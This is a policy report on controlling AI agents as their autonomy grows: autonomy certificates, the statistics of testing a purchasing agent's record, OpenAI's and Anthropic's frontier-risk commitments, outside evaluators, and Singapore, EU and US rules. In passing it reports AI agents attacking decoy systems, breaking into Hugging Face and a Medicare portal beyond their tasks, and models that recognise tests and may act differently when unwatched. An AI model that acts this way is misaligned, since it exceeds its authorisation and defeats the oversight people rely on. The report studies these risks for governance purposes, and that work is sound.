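ExxonMobil holds both of its example agents one level below the highest they are capable of. One, which finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, is capable of A4 but stays at A3 because a bad repair can corrupt other systems. The other, which helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, could work at A3 but only gives advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

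The scheme is less precise about promotion. A company may raise an agent's level as its systems for reversing mistakes improve and "operational confidence grows", but the scheme sets no test for how much confidence is enough. The capability ceiling also suits narrow work badly, because some tasks can be done unattended without any ability to reason, as when a bank's standing order pays the rent for years.

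Risk-tiering frameworks address the related question of how strict the controls on an agent should be. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and how easily people can reverse its actions. An agent that scores 3 on any dimension or operates at L5 goes in the highest of three tiers, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset one serious risk.

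When the purchasing agent only drafts payments, it scores 2 for authority because it creates content. Once it pays suppliers itself, it scores 3, which moves it to the top tier if it wasn't there already. The recommended controls then include outside validation and continuous monitoring, and the agent may need the board's approval.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may disagree about the scores, and a disagreement over one score can change an agent's tier. They describe transaction agents as executing payments, but give their sample agent a 1 for authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems. An authority score of 3 would move it from the middle tier to the top.

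None of the twelve dimensions covers how well the agent has performed. An agent that has made 10,000 correct payments gets the same tier as an identical one installed yesterday. The manager can use the tier to decide how much evidence and control to demand, but needs other information to decide whether the agent has earned more autonomy.

### Autonomy certificates

Both schemes leave the judgement to the company that wants to use the agent. Feng and colleagues instead propose that an outside body issue an autonomy certificate, which states the highest level, from L1 to L5, at which a particular agent can operate in a particular environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a private company.

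The developer gives the certificate issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer runs its own private tests, then either grants the certificate or asks for changes. A new model, prompt, tool or environment can void the certificate, because any of them may change when the agent involves its user. The developer would then have to apply again, though minor updates might get a faster review.

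An L4 certificate could assure the purchasing company's bank that the agent asks a person before it takes consequential actions. If the company later gave the agent a new payment tool, the assurance might lapse until someone had tested the agent with that tool.

The certificate limits how independently an agent acts but doesn't establish that the agent is safe. An agent could ask for approval every time, as certified, and still present the clerk with forged invoices. Feng and colleagues note that an agent that needs only simple approval to earn money may be about as risky as one that earns it alone. The manager still needs to know how often the agent is wrong.

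### What a clean record proves

Suppose the clerk checks *n* of the agent's payments and finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. With a failure rate of 0.1%, that chance drops below 5% at 2,995 payments. After about 3,000 clean payments, the clerk can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For other low rates, dividing three by the rate gives roughly the number needed.

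| Failure rate to rule out | Clean payments needed | Wrong payments at that rate, out of 4,000 a day | Clerk's working days at 40 checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 40 a day | 7.5 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4 a day | 75 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 2 a week | 750 |
| 0.00125% | 240,000 | 1 a month | 6,000 |

A payment counts as a success only if someone has confirmed that it was correct. The agent makes 3,000 payments in six hours, but one clerk needs 75 working days to check them. Even then, the company has shown only that the agent probably makes fewer than four wrong payments a day. Four wrong payments averaging £500 each would cost £2,000 a day. To show that the agent makes fewer than one wrong payment a month, the clerk would have to check payments for 24 years.

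The payments also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 payments went to 30 suppliers, 100 to each, and the agent either always reads a given supplier's invoices correctly or always misreads them. The company has then in effect run 30 trials, and if none failed, it could rule out only a failure rate above about 10%.

The manager should set the length of the test beforehand. An agent that makes a mistake on exactly 0.1% of payments has a 5% chance of making 3,000 payments without one. If the manager restarts the count after every mistake, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The manager could instead decide at the outset to allow one mistake in about 4,700 payments, or two in about 6,300, which would support the same conclusion as none in 3,000.

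He also needs a rule for taking autonomy away. If a single mistake were enough, an agent with a failure rate of 0.02%, five times better than required, would typically lose its autonomy within a day or two. Suppose instead that the limit is five wrong payments in one day. The same agent would reach that limit by bad luck about once in 700 working days. If its failure rate rose to 0.2%, it would reach the limit on nine days out of ten, provided that the company discovered the errors. A payment to a supplier who isn't on the approved list could end the agent's autonomy at once.

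### Why a good record may not last

An agent's record under supervision can make it look more reliable than it is. If the clerk corrects an account number before releasing a draft, the payment log shows a success. The company should therefore score the agent's drafts before anyone corrects them. Other people may also change their behaviour when the clerk leaves. Fraudsters, for example, have more reason to send forged invoices if they learn that nobody reads them.

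The agent may also behave differently when unsupervised. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives models' ability to recognise tests as one reason why a test shortly before release is insufficient. The purchasing company could add an intermediate stage in which the agent pays small invoices alone and the clerk checks a random sample afterwards. If the agent can't tell which payments the clerk will check, the sample is better evidence of how it behaves unsupervised.

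A model update can make the old record irrelevant even when the new model is better overall. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's internal benchmark of prompts designed to cause errors. At low reasoning effort, the error rate fell from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% for its successor. At the highest setting, the new model's rate was 4.3%. A company that lowered the effort to save money could therefore make its agent less reliable without changing the model. These prompts are much harder than ordinary invoices, so the purchasing agent's error rates would be lower. Its record should still specify the model and the reasoning effort setting.

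Retesting doesn't have to take another 75 days. The company can run the new model on the 3,000 invoices the clerk has already checked and compare the answers. It should add recent invoices to cover new suppliers and new kinds of fraud.

Rare, severe failures are the hardest to see in a record. A fault that affected one payment in 100,000 and cost £1 million each time would have a 97% chance of not appearing in 3,000 payments. Yet it would cost the company £10 per payment on average, 20 times as much as a fault that lost £500 on one payment in a thousand. A longer test would help very little, but a lower spending cap would limit the loss, so the manager should raise the cap more slowly than he reduces the clerk's involvement.

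### OpenAI's Critical threshold

AI companies also set conditions in advance for whole models. Unlike the purchasing agent's conditions, which loosen control once it proves reliable, these tighten control if a new model proves capable of serious harm.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

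GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical, and it did so in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running the browser. It also carried out a similar attack on an operating system. OpenAI had suspected since 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and it announced the designation on 1 September. Two days later it began to release the model, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

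In between, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the Hugging Face incident, with decoy systems that a model might attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that Astra would never attack. Even 100 tests without an attack would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

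Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards may wrongly flag customers' legitimate work as misuse, and that a task running through the API then stops. A purchasing agent built on Astra could halt halfway through a batch of payments.

The threshold affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, paused some training and tightened its controls before release. But it never stopped all work on the model, and it had already restarted its largest training run by the time it announced the designation. Whether this satisfied the rule to halt depends on when the model crossed the threshold and when OpenAI had specified adequate standards, both of which OpenAI decides. Under the framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders make the final decision and a board committee oversees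 them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't state how much assurance those safeguards must provide. The Astra case supports this criticism. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework sets no numerical standard that readers could use to check that conclusion.

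In the framework, OpenAI also expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI already suspected that Astra had reached Critical but was still promising the revision. In late October, Help Net Security was still citing the April 2025 version. Who does this work is also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

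By then, OpenAI had released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, at half the price of its predecessor. It kept the protections built for Astra. OpenAI suggests using Terra to read invoices and enter the details into accounting software, so the purchasing company could soon be running a model in the highest risk category for its most routine task. The company wouldn't need Terra's hacking abilities and would have good reason to keep the agent away from systems it could attack.

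### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. An earlier version committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

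The new condition reflects an argument about competition. If a company without a lead stops alone, its rivals overtake it, and the most capable models may then come from less careful developers. On that view, keeping the promise could make the world less safe.

The objection is that when competition is most intense, a company is least likely to have a significant lead and most tempted to cut corners. A promise that lapses under those conditions does little to prevent corner-cutting. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company has a lead, because they can't see its rivals' unreleased models.

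OpenAI's framework has an exception for competition too, but a narrower one. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI didn't invoke this exception in *Path to Astra*, where it argued that its safeguards were sufficient.

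Companies still pause work when they judge it necessary, although Transformer, a news site about AI policy, called Anthropic's change "the end of voluntary pauses". Both companies halted some of their work after the incidents of summer 2026, and Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Anthropic did give up a promise that would have let outsiders predict a pause and object if it didn't happen.

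### Letting outsiders in

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These evaluators would work inside the companies and could examine training, question staff and follow a model from its early stages.

Apollo Research argues that this access is necessary because testing the finished model comes too late for some risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, mostly ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Apollo does this kind of work and stands to gain from more of it, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

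Anthropic has moved further towards its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic argues that outsiders can examine information that is too commercially sensitive or too useful to attackers to publish, and then report their conclusions.

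Accenture may not be an independent evaluator of Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Nonprofits in Anthropic's pilot schemes would use their own funding, which avoids that conflict but limits how much they can do.

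OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the looser White House accord of 29 September and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

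OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whichever account of the dismissals is right, that fear would make evaluators' interviews less useful, even if their formal access were good.

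Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The September pledges give evaluators no power to stop a training run or a release. The main pressure on companies comes from publication, and companies can weaken it by controlling what is published, as Anthropic did when it redacted parts of METR's November review.

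### When commitments hold

The companies' record in 2026 suggests that advance commitments work best when keeping them is much less damaging to the company than breaking them in public. OpenAI could restrict Astra's hacking tools and still sell the model to most of its customers. Halting all development would have been far more damaging, and the rule was vague enough to allow partial pauses instead. Anthropic removed its most burdensome promise before the summer, when it would have had to decide whether to keep it.

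Competition matters partly because companies can't see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies applied comparable standards. In December it proposed shared capability limits, under which each developer would have to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models exceed a limit. That would remove some of the disadvantage of being cautious. OpenAI didn't specify who would enforce the limits.

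The proposal would also need a common measure. OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from the company's internal code.

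A commitment is harder to loosen when someone outside the company can enforce it. OpenAI (2026) moved toward this in May with its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies relevant parts of its voluntary rules to legal requirements in California and the EU. Where a commitment becomes a legal requirement, the company can no longer drop it just by publishing a new version of its rules.

The purchasing company can do something similar on a small scale. The manager wants the savings from promoting the agent, so he shouldn't be the only judge of its record. He could ask the bank to enforce the agent's payment limit and raise it only when the company's auditor confirms that the agent has passed the agreed test. Lowering the limit should be much easier, and a phone call from the clerk could be enough.

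## What governments ask as agents become more independent

Unlike a bank's payment limit on one customer, a government's rule can apply to everyone. Laws change slowly, so it matters whether a duty automatically becomes stricter when the purchasing company moves its agent from L4 to L5, or stays the same until someone rewrites it.

Singapore has detailed, voluntary guidance for organisations that use agents. The EU has a binding law that covers agents but doesn't treat them as a separate category, and its most relevant duties don't apply yet. The US federal government relies on voluntary standards and a promise by six companies.

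### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for any organisation that uses agents, whether it builds or buys them. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

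The advice has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions. An organisation should assess and limit the risks before it deploys an agent, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls from design through to daily use, and enable users to act responsibly. The first three largely repeat the familiar principles of limited access, approval, testing, monitoring and accountability. The fourth adds a concern that if agents take over the tasks on which new staff learn the job, nobody may be able to do the work by hand when the agent fails. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the points IMDA expanded in May.

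IMDA describes what an agent can do on two scales, action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions that the agent's tools and permissions allow, so it is close to access. Autonomy depends on how closely people are involved, which IMDA rates in four steps adapted from the scale of Feng and colleagues, and on the agent's instructions. By this definition, an agent that must follow a fixed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgement, even if nobody is watching either.

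Both scales feed into the risk assessment. The possible impact of a failure is greater if the agent can change data, handle sensitive information or do things that are hard to reverse. The likelihood of failure rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted outside material. The purchasing company raised the likelihood when it took the clerk out of the process, and the possible impact when it gave the agent the right to pay. A company that repeated the assessment after each change would find that it needed stronger controls, even if IMDA's guidance stayed the same.

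Under the May version, organisations should also decide in advance which events start a review, such as a new model, a modified tool or a drop in performance. A small change to a prompt may need only a light check, but IMDA lists "autonomy adjustments" among the material changes that may need a full governance review. This links reviews directly to rises in autonomy, but only those that somebody has decided on. If the clerk simply stops opening the drafts, the agent becomes more autonomous without an adjustment that would start a review.

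IMDA prefers to limit agents with access controls that block a tool, rather than with prompts that tell the agent not to use it. It also recommends preventing users from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, if a clerk is not allowed to change a supplier's bank details, an agent acting for the clerk should not be able to change them either.

### Checkpoints for people

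IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It instead recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to reserve for their own approval. Choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median would count as unusual behaviour.

Irreversible actions are the awkward category for the purchasing company, because IMDA's examples include making payments, so the clerk would have to approve every payment. But the same document also describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. The company would have to decide for itself to adopt that narrower reading.

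In January, IMDA advised organisations to train their reviewers and audit human oversight regularly, but said little about how to do either. The newer version suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The purchasing company would spot its problem at once from a log full of seven-second approvals. It would learn less from the rejection rate, unless it also planted forged invoices in the queue.

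IMDA now also recommends that an agent's action fail by default when no reviewer can be reached. This matters most at night or during a staff shortage, when a company might otherwise let pending actions proceed without review to avoid delay.

### What the case studies add

More than a dozen organisations contributed examples to the May version. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle all its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it.

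| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them with the requester's confirmation; a reviewer audits a selection biweekly |
| 30% | Failed connections, accounting codes | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

The same agent therefore has different levels of autonomy for different actions, which suits real work better than one level for the whole agent. But the scoring's reliability depends on the judgements behind it. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but withdrawing someone's access to a file doesn't erase what they have already read. The person who asks for the action also confirms it, so the confirmation doesn't protect against an improper request. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence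 fees but gives no error rate.

The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, most resembles the purchasing agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that limits which records the agent may use and how much it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never sees salaries or account numbers, only reference codes. The authority covers only one payroll run, so a person has to decide each month whether to grant it again.

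Larger organisations apply more scrutiny to agents with more autonomy. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels, with a light review for the lowest and a broader technical review for higher ones. It won't enable the higher levels until it has software that enforces its policies while an agent is running. Agents included in outside vendors' products can operate only within those products by default. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, widened access to its coding agents in stages. It first limited them to its own staff and low-risk systems, with no connections to external tools. During that stage, it built central logging and tested its defences before admitting developers from other agencies.

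Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain systems, is much more permissive. It runs 26 agents around the clock and gives them access to as much company information as possible. Its employees vet what outsiders send to its one public-facing agent, but the company expects to drop this check as the agent improves. It doesn't explain what evidence would justify that. These examples show that practice varies, but they are weak evidence about which controls work because the companies chose what to report.

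Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* confirms that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. One clear advantage of voluntary compliance is that IMDA could add the guidance on autonomy adjustments and reviewers' response times within four months of launch, without involving a legislature. But a company can skip a review if it expects the review to cost it money.

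### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions or predictions. This definition determines which systems fall under the Act. It includes systems with a little autonomy as well as those with a great deal, and it attaches no extra duties to the more autonomous ones.

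The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has invited bids for technical help with evaluating agents' safety and security.

Most of the demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are defined largely by their use. One group is AI in products that already need safety approval. The other, in Annex III of the Act, covers eight areas listed by the law firm Arthur Cox, including employment, education, critical infrastructure, essential services and law enforcement. Paying suppliers is in none of them, so the purchasing agent is not high-risk, whether it drafts 40 payments for a clerk or makes 4,000 by itself. An agent the company used to rank job applicants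 would be high-risk even if a manager made every final decision.

An agent's autonomy can indirectly affect whether it is classed as high-risk. A system in a listed area is exempt from that class if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people. An agent that converts applications to a common format might qualify, but it could lose the exemption if it later began to decide which applications were complete enough to consider.

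Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are those who develop a system, or have it developed, and market it as their own. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Assigning it to a clerk who has seven seconds to review each decision and a manager who resents delays would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

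The third paragraph of Article 14, the one most directly relevant to growing autonomy, requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. High-risk systems therefore need more oversight as they become more autonomous, even if the law doesn't change. If a recruitment agent moved from recommending rejections to sending them, measures that had been adequate might no longer comply. The paragraph doesn't specify how much oversight must increase with autonomy. Since people often approve dangerous actions when asked, adding an approval button may not be enough.

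Raising autonomy can also count as a "substantial modification", a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects whether the system complies. The system then needs a new assessment, and a deployer that makes the change takes on the provider's duties. This gives companies a reason not to remove safeguards casually. A provider can avoid reassessment by having the system assessed at the higher level of autonomy from the start.

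### Duties that have been postponed

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Arthur Cox reports that the start date for the Annex III areas moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the amending law to 27 July, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

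Companies can use the time to prepare, but the guidance is unfinished. On 19 May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence how regulators classify systems. According to the newsletter p4sc4l, the draft would stop a vendor from forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service while advertising the product for recruitment or finance. That matters for general-purpose office agents, because the same agent could screen job applicants and pay invoices.

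Some duties already apply. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents meant to interact with people, so a supplier's employee who receives an email from the purchasing agent should be able to tell that an AI system sent it. The Act also prohibits harmful manipulation. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* gives the same date for most of the enforcement powers of the Commission and national authorities. These rules apply equally at L4 and L5.

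Autonomy has more influence on the rules for the models that agents run on. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and it says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The developer must then manage the model's risks, including those from its autonomous capabilities. This duty depends on what the model can do, not on how much autonomy a customer grants it, so it would be the same whether or not the purchasing company's clerk still checked the payments.

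The European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the law to classify the purchasing agent itself as high-risk, because it falls outside the eight areas in Annex III. The Commission can add uses within those areas on its own authority, and must consider how autonomously a system acts when it does so, but it cannot add a new area.

### The United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* in February 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for common protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. NIST invited comments on agent security until 9 March and on a paper about identity and authorisation until 2 April.

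NIST's initiative imposes no duties that could be tightened as agents become more independent, but it could supply something that duties need, such as a shared standard for agent identifiers. NIST says the initiative aims to help agents spread "with confidence" and to cement American dominance in the technology, so restraint is not its main purpose.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 contains commitments by companies that build AI, but none by the companies that buy it. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". It has had some effect,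 since OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as fulfilling it.

Illinois has its own audit law, so outside scrutiny doesn't depend entirely on such promises. Whether an audit accounts for growing autonomy depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the auditor only checks that a company follows its own policy, the company can keep passing without updating that policy as its agents become more independent.

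### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Trigger | Duty | Enforcement | Provision for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | An organisation deploys an agent | Assess risks, set limits and checkpoints, monitor, and consider a full review when autonomy changes | None of its own; general law still applies | IMDA can revise it at any time |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use in a listed area or a regulated product | Oversight in proportion to risk, autonomy and context, among other duties | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, once the duties apply | The Commission can add uses within listed areas; new areas need legislation |
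| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The model's capabilities, including autonomy | The developer manages systemic risks | The Commission, with the same maximum fines | The Commission can designate more models |
| NIST's initiative | None | None; it produces voluntary guidelines and research | None | NIST consults and publishes |
| White House accord | A company signs | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | None in law | Depends on the signatories and the White House |

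The framework that adjusts most directly to changes in an agent's autonomy isn't binding, and most ordinary business payments fall outside the law that allows large fines.

### Use, autonomy or a general duty

Critics of rules based on use argue that an agent's task is a poor guide to what it will do. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had been asked to research medical spending, a task that made it look like a harmless research assistant. A company could also keep an agent's official purpose the same for years while giving it new tools, less supervision and the right to delegate work.

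Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, make a related argument that rules concentrating on the model are inadequate for agents that set their own sub-goals, change plans and pass tasks to other agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*. Yet Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and their co-authors built their proposal by extending NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk to agents, so they evidently found its general principles worth keeping.

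Banking offers some support for general duties. In 2011, US supervisors issued guidance on the risks of banks' statistical models. In *Agent Risk Management*, quintona points out that the guidance doesn't mention invented answers or malicious prompts, but that for a long time examiners still used it when a bank used generative AI. A duty to understand a model, test it and monitor its limits made sense for both credit scores and chatbots. However, banks have supervisors who inspect them. Until something goes wrong, a general duty may have little effect on a company that nobody inspects.

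Governments could instead create a fixed legal class for highly autonomous agents. European data protection law already draws a similar line. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This gives companies a reason to add a person who approves whatever the system recommends, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. In 2023, five years after the regulation took effect, the EU's Court of Justice limited one version of this by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. France's data protection authority has since published a note on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*.

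A class for L5 agents would have the same weakness, which Narayanan and Kapoor warned of, because the purchasing company could stay at L4 on paper by keeping the clerk. Fixed classes are easier to enforce than general duties, but general duties are harder to avoid this way, as long as someone can tell when an organisation has failed to meet them.

Legislators could combine a general duty with a list of specific events that require an organisation to reassess its oversight. They should choose events that leave a record, such as removing an approval step, connecting an agent to a payment system, replacing its model or raising its spending limit. An inspector could then check whether a review followed each event without having to decide the agent's level of autonomy. The clerk's fading attention would not appear in these records, so the organisation would also have to log the time of each approval,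 which would show that the clerk spent seven seconds on each payment.
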